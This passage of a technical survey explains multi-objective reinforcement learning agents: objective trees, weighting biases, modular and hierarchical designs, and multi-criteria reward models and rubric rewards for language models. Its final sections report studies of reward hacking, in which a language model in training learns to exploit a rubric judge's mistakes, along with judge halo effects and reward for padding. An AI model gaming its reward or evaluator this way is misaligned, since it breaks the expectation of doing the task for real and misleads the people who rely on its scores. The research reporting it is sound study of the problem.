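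priority = [ max(M, S) + min(M, E) + min(S, E) ] / 3

If a ship is under no suspicion of smuggling (S = 0) and its mismatch and escape scores both rise from 0 to 1, its priority rises from 0 to 2/3. If the mismatch score rises first, each change adds 1/3. If the escape score rises first, it adds nothing, and the mismatch score then adds 2/3. Averaged over the two orders, the mismatch score contributes 1/2 and the escape score contributes 1/6.

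If the same two changes happen to a ship already under strong suspicion (S = 1), the credits are reversed: the mismatch gets 1/6 and the ability to escape gets 1/2. The patrol already had grounds for suspicion, so the most important new information is that the ship may get away. A single list of average importance would miss this difference, because all three scores are equally important over the full range from the least to the most threatening ship.

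The patrol's commander may want to see all six criteria in the tree, while a provincial governor who only has to approve the decision may prefer a version that leaves out how the patrol judged the ability to escape. The index assigns the mismatch the same credit in both versions. Labreuche and Fossier include this consistency among six requirements and show that only this index meets all six.

Another of their requirements is that a group's credit must equal the sum of its members' credits, which means that gains and losses can still cancel. For a weighted sum, the index is simply the weighted difference on each objective:

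Iᵢ = wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)

The reservoir's power group would therefore get zero again. An older measure, compellingness, uses the absolute value of the difference instead. Adding up these values gives power a score of 10, second only to flood protection's 13, but the reader can't tell whether power gained or lost. The cancellation measure compares these two kinds of total.

The index is practical for large trees because a program calculating one objective's credit can treat every branch that doesn't contain that objective as a single unit. For one reservoir objective, this takes 64 evaluations of the overall score, compared with 4,096 without groups. On random trees with 91 to 100 criteria, computing one index took a median of about 1.2 seconds. Labreuche and Fossier had not yet tested whether the results helped users.

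*Explanation with the Winter value* (Labreuche, 2022) applies the same index to the quality of service on a metro line. Each of the 24 criteria is one of four measures, such as punctuality, on one of three segments of the line, during either peak or off-peak hours. The tree divides the criteria first into peak and off-peak, then by segment. If peak-hour trains became more punctual on one segment and less punctual on another, the two changes could cancel in the peak-hour total. A tree that divided the criteria by segment first would show the gain and the loss separately.

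### Splitting a branch changes its weight

The calculations so far take the weights as given, but people's weights can depend on how an analyst draws the tree. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight trees with three objectives, described by three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

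*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested whether instruction and training could prevent the bias, using a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents showed it, and the total weight the residents gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. The students may not be a good guide to the public, since some reportedly treated the task as an exercise in minimising the bias.

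An effect as strong as the residents' could reverse the reservoir agent's decision. Suppose a designer splits city water into water for homes, schools and hospitals, and gives each part the weight that city water had before. If all three parts are affected equally, the loss grows from 5 to 15 and the total falls from +5 to −5. The agent would now hold the water, although neither the reservoir nor anyone's needs have changed.

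*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* proposes that the bias arises because people respond mainly to the order of importance and only partly to how much more important one attribute is than another. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights within each part of the tree and then adjust them too little. Their model, built on this idea, estimates the bias and corrects for it.

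Weights averaged over a group are weaker evidence. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that average weights tend towards equality even when individuals' weights are far from equal. If the averages were exactly equal, splitting one of three objectives in two would raise its total weight from a third to a half. This would look like a strong splitting bias but would not show how any one person had behaved.

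The effect can go the other way when people weight the groups first and then divide each group's weight among its objectives. In the reservoir tree, townspeople have four of the twelve objectives and farmers have two, so townspeople need a third of the weight and farmers a sixth for all objectives to count equally. Someone who starts with a quarter for each group and moves only halfway to these figures will give townspeople 7/24 and farmers 5/24. Each of the farmers' objectives then counts about 43 per cent more than each of the townspeople's.

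Marttunen and colleagues found this pattern, which they call the asymmetry bias, in their collection of real decisions. They compared the smallest and largest branches in 103 sets of weights from trees with uneven branches. In 71 per cent of the sets, objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. This fits the idea that people start from equal weights, but the weights of the main groups were generally not close to equal. In another part of the study, the lowest averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. The researchers also could not know people's true priorities, so some small branches may have deserved their high weights.

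When people use a tree to choose an agent's weights, the tree can influence their choices. An explanation that uses the same tree can then describe the agent's preferences accurately without revealing that influence. A designer could check for the influence by asking the same people to weight the objectives again with a different tree. Large differences between the two sets of weights would be a reason to discuss the weights before relying on any explanation.

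### Groups named by people and groups found from data

Objectives that share a name can still cancel each other out when grouped. In the power group, this month's and next season's power are both about electricity, but they compete for the same water. Data on the results of many decisions can reveal such conflicts. At Tono Dam, for instance, the statistical method separated the irrigation shortages in May and in winter from the other irrigation measures, although most people would probably group them all together.

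Marttunen, Haag and colleagues recommend checking correlations when building a tree. They tested this on data from a Swiss wastewater project with 18 objectives. Of the 153 pairs of objectives, 59 had a positive correlation above 0.4 and 20 had a negative correlation of similar strength. Positively correlated objectives are candidates for merging, while strong negative correlations indicate trade-offs that may decide the outcome. The researchers warn that such a trade-off is easy to miss if its two objectives are in different branches, because people who weight one branch at a time never compare them directly. Explanations that use group totals can instead hide a trade-off within a branch, because two conflicting objectives can cancel out.

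Another way to form groups is to ask what an agent learns well together. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, train one policy on all tasks and then estimate how well it would do after further training on various random sets of them. The affinity of tasks i and j is the average estimate over the sets that contain both:

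Uᵢⱼ = (1/nᵢⱼ) Σ f(S)

Here f(S) is the estimated performance for set S, and nᵢⱼ is the number of sampled sets that include both task i and task j. If three sets contain both, with estimates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the affinity is 0.7. A clustering algorithm then searches for groups of tasks that have high affinities with each other. Estimating performance from the policy's gradients takes up to 26 times less computation than training on every set.

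The groups worked well for learning. With ten robot-arm tasks split into three groups, each with its own policy, the average success rate was 94.0 per cent. The same training method reached 82.0 per cent without groups, and random groups reached only 58.2 per cent. Two groups gave 89.5 per cent and four gave 95.1 per cent, so a fourth group added little.

Groups that help an agent learn may not help explain its decisions. The robot's tasks were separate jobs, whereas a single release of water affects all of the reservoir's objectives. Two objectives might also have a high affinity because they require similar skills, such as predicting how much water will flow into the reservoir, but still conflict in a particular decision. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could name the groups or use them to understand an agent.

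Data may be more useful for correcting groups people have already named. If past decisions showed that this month's power often rose when next season's power and grid stability fell, the designer could split the group into "power now" and "power reliability". The reservoir's totals would then be +13 for flood, −9 for supply, +5 for power now, −5 for power reliability and +1 for river. The MSX would have four terms: flood protection and "power now" outweigh supply and "power reliability". This explanation is twice as long as the one with the original groups, but the only loss still cancelled within a group is the two units inside river.

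## Do agents built from modules explain themselves?

An objective tree changes the explanation but not the agent. Rosero's suggestion of "hierarchical or modular approaches" could also have meant building the agent itself from parts, so that its structure shows some of the reasons for its choices.

The word "hierarchical" can refer to two different ways of dividing an agent, which Simpkins and Isbell (2019) distinguish in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*. The parts of a modular agent work at the same time, each for its own objective, whereas an agent in hierarchical reinforcement learning divides its task over time, for instance by choosing an intermediate goal and then working out the steps to reach it.

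One example of a modular agent is a simulated rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can be in 15,625 combinations of positions. A food module can ignore the wolf and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each has only 625 combinations to learn. Each module is easier to understand than the whole agent, but the rabbit can make only one move at a time, so the agent needs a way to combine the modules' preferences.

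### Adding up the modules' values

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) give each module its own reward, from which it calculates a value for every possible action. A central arbiter adds up these values and takes the action with the highest total.

Adding up the modules' values for each action can find a compromise that would be missed if each module recommended only a single action. Suppose the reservoir agent can open the gates fully, halfway or not at all. A flood module values these actions at 10, 8 and 0, and a supply module values them at 0, 8 and 10. If each recommended only its best action, the flood module would recommend opening the gates fully and the supply module would recommend keeping them closed. The totals are 10, 16 and 10, so the arbiter opens the gates halfway.

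The modules provide the separate values that an RDX needs, so this design allows an explanation in the form of a sum with one term per module. With twelve modules, the reservoir agent's explanation would still be the same twelve-row table as before.

As with drQ and HRA, the result depends on which next action each module uses in its updates. Russell and Zimdars show that the agent reaches the best overall policy if each module learns with Sarsa, which uses the next action the agent actually takes. With ordinary Q-learning, the modules have the same flaw as HRA, and the agent behaves worse overall.

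### Why selfish modules get stuck

Modules are selfish if each one assumes that it will control every later action. This is why the reservoir agent in the earlier example waited every day instead of using its water, and Laroche and colleagues show that it can also trap a moving agent. In their example, the agent stands next to a wall, with three pieces of fruit two steps away in the three other directions. Each piece is worth 1 and has its own module. With a discount factor of 0.9, the modules give these values to walking into the wall and to moving towards the first fruit:

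| Module | Walk into the wall | Move towards fruit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Fruit 2 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Fruit 3 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| **Total** | **2.43** | **2.358** |

Moving towards one fruit takes the agent away from the other two, so walking into the wall has a higher total. The agent does this forever and collects nothing. An RDX would correctly show that the wall keeps the agent closer to two of the fruits, but that doesn't justify staying there.

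More objectives can make the problem worse. With two equally valuable uses for its water, the reservoir agent waits forever only if the discount factor is above 1/2. With twelve, it would wait forever at any discount factor above 1/12, because every module would calculate the value of waiting as if its own use would get the water tomorrow.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and a module for each. With selfish modules and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At 0.4, the modules gave little weight to distant fruit and the player did almost as well as possible. But when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, these modules could no longer detect distant fruit reliably.

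A better solution was to compute each module's values on the assumption, as in drQ, that the arbiter would choose the next action. This also worked almost as well as possible, and it handled noise better. However, Laroche and colleagues could guarantee the best overall policy only if every module received the full state, because the arbiter's next choice depends on all the fruit. In the maze, each module received only the player's position and whether its own fruit was still there. A module with so little input is easy to understand, but its values may depend on a poor prediction of what the agent will do next.

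### When modules use different units

Adding the modules' values also requires a common unit, which is a problem when different people design the modules. If the reservoir's city-water module used a unit one tenth the size of the others, its loss would be −50 instead of −5. The total would fall from +5 to −40, and the agent would hold the water. An explanation that cited the large loss of city water would describe the calculation correctly, but the real cause would be the mismatched units.

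Simpkins and Isbell tested this by multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten. A rabbit that added up its modules' values then scored significantly lower. They also summarise an earlier proof, based on Arrow's theorem about voting, that no arbiter can satisfy five reasonable requirements when there are three or more actions:

- It works with any set of modules.
- It takes an action that every module prefers.
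- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one module's values by a constant changes nothing.
- No module always gets its way.

An arbiter that adds up values fails the fourth requirement. Simpkins and Isbell's alternative, Arbi-Q, relaxes the fifth by giving the final decision to an arbiter that learns which module to follow in each state. The arbiter has its own reward: 1 for finding food, 0.5 for surviving a step without eating and 0 for meeting the wolf. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten no longer made any difference. The agent followed the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module when it was far away.

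With two modules, this behaviour is easy to describe. But if a user asks why the arbiter followed the wolf module, its values show only that doing so was worth more than following the food module, which is as uninformative as the household robot's 3.451. Splitting the arbiter's reward into parts would allow a better answer, but the user would again have to read a list of trade-offs.

The arbiter also grows with the number of modules. If it sees the full state, it stores one value per module in each state, whereas an undivided agent stores one per action. The rabbit has four possible moves, so an arbiter for two modules stores half as many values as an undivided agent, but an arbiter for twelve would store three times as many.

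### Letting one module win

Humphrys (1995) introduced W-learning, in which modules compete for control of the agent. *Deep W-Networks* (Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic, 2022) extended the method to larger problems by using neural networks instead of tables.

Each module has a preferred action and a W-value, which estimates how much its objective will lose if the agent does something else. The module with the highest W-value chooses the action. Every other module i then moves its W-value towards:

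Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − [rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

The first term is the module's expected return from its own preferred action, aᵢ. The part in brackets is the reward it actually received plus the best return it can expect from then on. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) prints the formula with the winner's action in the first term. This is probably a mistake, because with accurate values it would make every W-value zero on average.

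In the reservoir example, holding the water would be 6 units worse for the town-flooding objective than releasing it. No other objective has more than 5 units at stake, so the town-flooding module determines the action, and the agent releases the water. Even with a hundred objectives, the explanation needs to mention only that module and perhaps the runner-up.

It is short because the rule doesn't add up the smaller losses. If releasing the water no longer helped dam safety or this month's power, the reservoir's total would fall from +5 to −4, and an arbiter that added up the values would hold the water. W-learning would still release it, because 6 is more than any single loss on the other side. It would also never open the gates halfway in the earlier example, because no module ranks that action highest.

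Rosero and colleagues applied Deep W-learning to a web server that could switch between 42 configurations. The objectives were a fast response and a low cost, and the researchers generated the costs at random. They compared Deep W-learning with two agents that learned from a single combined reward: a deep Q-network (DQN) and a simpler method called ε-greedy. The table gives averages over the last hundred steps, with standard deviations, and lower values are better.

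| Method | Response time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep W-learning | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 |
| DQN | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 |
| ε-greedy | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 |

Deep W-learning had a slightly faster average response, but the difference was small compared with the variation. It also had the highest cost and the highest sum of the two columns. Its results varied more because it kept alternating between configurations, while the other agents mostly settled on one. When control switches between modules this often, knowing which module controlled one step gives little idea of what the agent will do next.

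### Bidding for control

A newer design replaces W-values with an auction. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a robot that feeds cats wandering around a shelter. Each cat has a module that bids for control, and the highest bidder steers the robot for a fixed number of steps. A module's bid reduces its reward, because otherwise all the modules learn to bid too high. One version penalizes only the winner, and the other penalizes every module.

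Shabadi and Mallik argue that the design is interpretable because an observer can always see which module is in control and therefore which objective the robot is pursuing. They trained the robot with eight cats and tested it with up to fourteen by adding copies of the same module, and even with fourteen, the display needs to name only one cat.

The main test used eight cats. A method's score was the number of cats fed minus the number that left unfed, averaged over ten training runs.

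| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, every module pays | 72.5 | 4.2 |
| Single policy, urgent cats count more | 51.8 | 14.3 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.4 | 4.2 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 2.4 |
| Single policy, plain sum of rewards | −51.6 | 5.3 |

A modular structure therefore doesn't have to make an agent perform worse. But the version with the best score is also the one in which winning is the less reliable sign of urgency. Shabadi and Mallik define a module's control gain as the difference between what it can expect if it wins the next auction and the least it can expect if it loses. If only the winner pays, and certain conditions hold, the module with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids. If every module pays, bids have to be partly random in equilibrium. With three or more modules and a clear first and second, the leading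 module's chance of winning is:

1 − (second-largest gain) / (2 × largest gain)

With gains of 6 and 5, the leading module wins only 58 per cent of the time. Even with a gain twice the second-largest, it wins only 75 per cent.

A module sometimes wins control by chance. When Shabadi and Mallik applied the auction to the video game Assault, with one module per enemy ship, most bids were zero and random tie-breaking decided most auctions. The agent still scored 556 points, compared with 359 for a single policy, perhaps because splitting up the objectives made them easier to learn. A display of the winning module would correctly show which ship the agent was pursuing, but the agent often chose that ship almost at random.

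The bids also depend on the other modules. If two cats are close together, either module can let the other steer the robot and still get its own cat fed, so both may bid low. A low bid can therefore mean that a cat isn't urgent or that another module is already taking the robot in the right direction. An observer would have to look at the other cats to tell which.

Like W-learning, the auction can send the robot to one urgent cat in a far corner when several less urgent cats are waiting together elsewhere. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this and suggest considering the urgency of whole groups.

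When objectives are of different kinds, someone has to make their bids comparable. In another test, the robot also had to keep its battery charged. The researchers gave the charging module a boost that depended on the battery level, and the robot ran out of power 0.07 times on average. The boost acts as a hidden weight, so an explanation of why the robot went to charge would have to mention it.

### Ranking the objectives

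A designer can avoid comparing units by ranking the objectives. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that learn policies for objectives ranked this way and proves that the algorithms converge to the best policy for the ranking.

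The algorithms that use action values filter the actions one objective at a time. They keep every action whose value on the first objective is within some tolerance of the best, then apply the second objective to the actions that remain, and so on. The explanation for rejecting an action is the objective that ruled it out.

Suppose the reservoir agent ranks dam safety first, town flooding second and city water third. Holding the water is 4 units worse for dam safety than the other action. With a tolerance of 1, the agent rejects holding the water because of dam safety, and the other eleven objectives have no effect. With a tolerance of 5 for every objective, both actions pass on dam safety, but the agent still rejects holding the water because it is 6 units worse for town flooding.

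This can keep explanations short even with many objectives. Suppose two actions are within the tolerance on each objective half the time, independently of the other objectives. The agent then checks about two objectives on average, and it reaches the twelfth in only 1 of 2,048 choices.

The lower-ranked objectives do worse as a result. If city water came first, with a tolerance of 1, the agent would hold the water no matter how badly that affected the town. The explanation "city water comes first" would be true and simple, but it would give the town's residents no reason to accept the ranking. Judged by the five requirements, a ranking handles different units well, as long as each tolerance uses the same unit as its objective, but it comes close to letting the top module determine every decision.

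A tolerance can also hide losses that build up over time. If the agent gives up one unit of dam safety at every step compared with the best available action, the total discounted loss at a discount factor of 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 units. An explanation of any single step would correctly report a loss of only one unit.

These agents have also been hard to train. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that earlier methods of this kind lacked theoretical guarantees and could fail to reach the goal. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* has since proved limits on how far its algorithm can fall short of the best possible strategy.

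### Explaining a step by its goal

Dividing an agent over time addresses a different problem, which is that a single step can be hard to explain. In one example, a simulated robot in a 12-by-12-metre arena has to visit a target on the left and another on the right, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle that mainly affects the route to the left. Researchers trained it with drQ on two objectives, reaching the targets and staying away from the obstacle.

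When the robot stands exactly between the targets, its values slightly favour a step east, and the obstacle hardly matters. This seems reasonable if the robot is heading for the right-hand target, but it might instead take one step east and then turn back to the left, where the obstacle should matter. The separate values describe only the next step, so an observer can't tell from them whether to intervene.

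The researchers then trained a second robot with two levels. The upper level picks one of 121 points in the arena as an intermediate goal, which the lower level should reach within ten steps. The lower level still learns separate values for navigation and the obstacle, but now for each goal.

Knowing the robot's goal makes the explanation much clearer. The robot preferred to step south when the obstacle stood between it and its goal, because the lower obstacle penalty outweighed the slower progress. When the way to the goal was clear, it preferred to step east, and the obstacle didn't affect the choice. The predicted obstacle penalty for the same step east was ten times as large in the first case as in the second, which an observer who didn't know the goal might have mistaken for an error.

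Both robots completed the task every time by the end of training, so the extra level did not reduce their success rate. But the researchers designed the hierarchy by hand, used only two objectives and did not test the explanations with people. They call a user study the most important next step. They also warn that a robot can behave perfectly before its values have settled, so its explanations may still be wrong at that point.

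Another limitation is that the upper level learned from a single reward. The robot could explain a step towards its goal in terms of navigation and the obstacle, but it couldn't explain its choice of goal in the same way.

This gap would matter more for the reservoir. Suppose the agent's goal is to lower the water by a metre before Friday's storm, and it can use either of two gates. Both gates release the same amount of water, so the choice between them may affect only fish migration, water temperature and this month's power. Explaining that choice would then take three terms instead of twelve. But the farmer and the city want to know why the agent is lowering the water at all, and that decision involves all twelve objectives. The hierarchy has moved the difficult trade-off to the choice of goal. It still helps, because one long explanation of the goal can cover many steps.

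Giving a module a clear goal may also make the agent behave worse. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) considers agents that divide their work into subroutines. If a subroutine ignores what happens after it ends, the agent may behave badly. For example, a robot told to leave a room might take the nearest door even though its next task is behind the other one. If the subroutine takes later rewards into account, the agent may have to learn and store much more. The paper shows that agents can often avoid both problems by calculating the later rewards from values at higher levels of the hierarchy. The robot could then choose the far door, but "it is leaving the room" would no longer fully explain why.

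### Explaining larger actions

Another option is to explain only actions large enough to be meaningful on their own. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, argue that a person may want to know why a kitchen robot chose a plate over a bowl for a piece of cake, but probably not why it moved its arm two centimetres to the left. Each action in their system is a complete movement, such as grasping whatever is at a given point in a camera image.

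They tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects of a certain shape in a set order of colours, and on a flying robot that looks for a place to land. The flying robot's objectives include finding a flat surface and keeping away from crowds. The system learns a separate map of values for each objective and chooses the point with the highest total.

The system's simplest explanation names the objective with the highest value for the chosen action, which can be misleading. Suppose every object in view scores 0.9 for shape, but the chosen one scores 0.5 for colour and the others score 0.1. The explanation would name shape, although colour decided the choice. The system can also produce an RDX, which would show a difference of zero for shape and 0.4 for colour.

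The explanations are short partly because both tasks have only two objectives. The bar chart shows the chosen action and the best action for each objective alone, so it has at most three actions and six bars. With twelve objectives, it could have thirteen actions and 156 bars. A second chart, which compares every pair of these actions, could grow from six bars to 936.

Lu and colleagues also turn the values into sentences and give them to a language model, so users can ask their own questions. With twelve objectives, this would spare users from reading hundreds of bars, but they would have to trust the language model to pick the values that matter.

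## What changes when a language model is trained on dozens of criteria?

Few of the agents described so far have more than six objectives, but developers now train some language models on more than thirty named criteria at a time. They usually start with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Training then adjusts the language model to write responses that score higher.

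A single score, like the household robot's 3.451, doesn't show how much each criterion contributed. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a response that owes 40 per cent of its score to helpfulness and 60 per cent to length. Anyone who saw this split would know that the reward model rewarded padding.

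Named scores make a reward built from dozens of criteria readable, but a score may not measure what it is named for. Even accurate scores may not explain what the language model does after training.

### Nineteen scores and a gate

Wang and colleagues built a reward model called ArmoRM, which predicts nineteen ratings for each response, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. It learned the ratings from eight existing datasets, each of which covers only some of them.

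A small second network, the gate, combines the nineteen ratings. It reads only the user's request and gives each rating a weight, so safety can count for a lot when a request might lead to a harmful answer and for little in a maths problem. The gate learns how to weight the ratings from pairs of responses in which one is known to be preferred.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a toddler, and ArmoRM scores a detailed answer and a cautious one. This example uses only three objectives, and its numbers are invented.

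| Objective | Weight | Detailed | Cautious | Weighted difference (cautious minus detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.06 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.63** | **0.71** | **+0.08** |

This is a form of reward decomposition, and the last column works like an RDX. The cautious answer wins because its advantage in safety outweighs its disadvantages in correctness and helpfulness. But with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the detailed answer would win by 0.77 to 0.66. The gate that sets the weights is a neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, so a user can see that safety received a weight of 0.5 but not which words in the request led to it.

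The labels can also mislead. Most of the nineteen ratings tend to rise with verbosity, and the gate can't correct for this because its weights are never negative. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract part of the verbosity rating v from each rating rᵢ:

corrected rᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢv

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity, and λ is 0.5, its corrected helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. An explanation that calls this number "helpfulness" leaves out the length penalty of 0.3. Length may still affect the corrected ratings on requests unlike those in the reference dataset.

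Some of the nineteen objectives are nearly the same. Two datasets rate helpfulness, one with human raters and the other with GPT-4, and ArmoRM keeps the two ratings separate because the raters followed different instructions. If each had a weight of 0.1, a user could easily miss that helpfulness counted for 0.2 in total.

RewardBench tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on and 89.3 for a model with about forty times as many parameters. Splitting up the reward therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but the researchers did not test whether the split helped anyone understand a decision.

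A later reward model, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), drops the gate and takes the plain average of five scores, so there are no weights to explain. The disadvantage is that safety counts as much in a maths problem as in a question about medicine.

### Criteria written for each request

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced fixed lists of objectives with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular request. A language model judge checks a response against each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a rubric has one essential, one important and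 two optional criteria, a response that meets the essential one and one optional one earns 1.3/2.3, or about 0.57.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best. Models trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, a test based on medical conversations, than models trained with a judge that had no rubric. People can read the rubric, but they can't split the reward into contributions from each criterion.

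Rubrics have since grown longer. *RubricHub* (2026) contains about 110,000 requests with rubrics, and the rubrics for writing and medicine average more than thirty criteria each. The criteria change from one request to the next, whereas the reservoir agent has the same twelve objectives every day. A user could read thirty verdicts on one response but would have no fixed list of objectives for describing the model's overall behaviour.

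### Keeping one reward from drowning another

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages that response.

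Adding up several rewards before normalizing them across a group of responses loses information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one of which fails both. The advantages are about −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one or both. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. The better response now gets 1.41 if it passes both and 0.71 if it passes only one.

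They tested this with two and three rewards. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to solve maths problems within a length limit scored 53.1 per cent on a hard competition test, compared with 50.2 per cent when trained with GRPO. Only 0.2 per cent of its answers were too long, compared with 2.1 per cent with GRPO.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, extended the idea to long rubrics by grouping the criteria. For chat, they defined five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. A language model assigned each criterion to one group. During ordinary training, the total rubric score kept rising while the communication style score stagnated. Within that group, conciseness scores fell steadily, but the group's total partly hid the decline, much as cancellation does in an objective tree.

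Their solution calculates an advantage for each group and weights the groups equally. The table shows average win rates on a chat benchmark late in training.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8% |
| Weighted sum of all criteria | 67.4% |
| Average of the group scores | 64.8% |
| Average of the group advantages | 72.5% |

Simply averaging the group scores did worse than the ordinary weighted sum. Xia and colleagues attribute this to groups with widely spread scores, which dominated the average. In medicine, where the criteria were more evenly divided among the groups, their method gained only 1.9 points over the weighted sum. They gained about as much with the method from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step.

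Computing advantages separately for each group of criteria makes the reward harder to interpret. If the scores in one group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and those in another have 0.5, a lead of 0.1 points counts five times as much in the first group. The relative value of a point in each group therefore changes with every set of responses, even though the groups' nominal weights are equal.

Equal weights also let a response make up for a serious failure by doing well elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) limits this by sorting a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. This could shorten an explanation from thirty verdicts to five or fewer. But the judge gives only one verdict per group, so the user can't see which criterion the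 response failed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which failing any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. The explanation for a rejected response then needs to name only the failed criterion, as with ranked objectives.

### Do the scores measure what their names say?

A judge that likes a response overall may rate it too highly on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve language models score essays on several traits. The scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26 after adjusting for overall essay quality. This was about the same as for human raters with a strong halo effect and much higher than for those with almost none.

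Some correlation between ratings is legitimate, because a better answer is often both more correct and more helpful. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) relies on this in assuming that such ratings rise with people's overall preference. But when ratings correlate because of a halo effect, an explanation may present one general impression as several independent reasons. Overlapping criteria have a similar effect even when the judge is perfect, because a response gets credit for the same quality more than once, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out.

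Judges can also miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to texts and compared the verdicts of seven judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts the same when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. A judge can therefore be consistent without measuring the intended quality.

Training can make the scores less accurate, because the language model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked this with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel models rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training in medicine. With a stronger judge, it stayed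 between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was to accept a response that met only some of a criterion's requirements.

### From the reward to the model's behaviour

Even perfectly accurate scores describe a finished response, not how the language model came to write it. They can show why the reward favours one response over another, but the language model doesn't consult the judge when it answers a user. The reward is also not the only influence on its behaviour. As Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explain, training typically maximises:

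expected reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Because of this penalty, some of the trained model's habits come from earlier training and not from any criterion in the rubric.

The weights can also be a poor guide to what the model learns. In maths experiments, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on staying within the length limit from 1 to 0.5 and kept the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong answers hardly changed, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. A user who knew that correctness counted twice as much as brevity could easily have expected longer answers than the model gave. The share of overlong answers rose clearly only when they lowered the weight on length to 0.25. The model's behaviour followed the weights more predictably when only correct answers could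 earn the reward for brevity.

Sometimes a criterion that is easy to meet provides much of the reward. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a phase of training in which a model could earn reward for using the requested language even when its answer was wrong. In that phase, 44 to 82 per cent of all the reward went to wrong answers.

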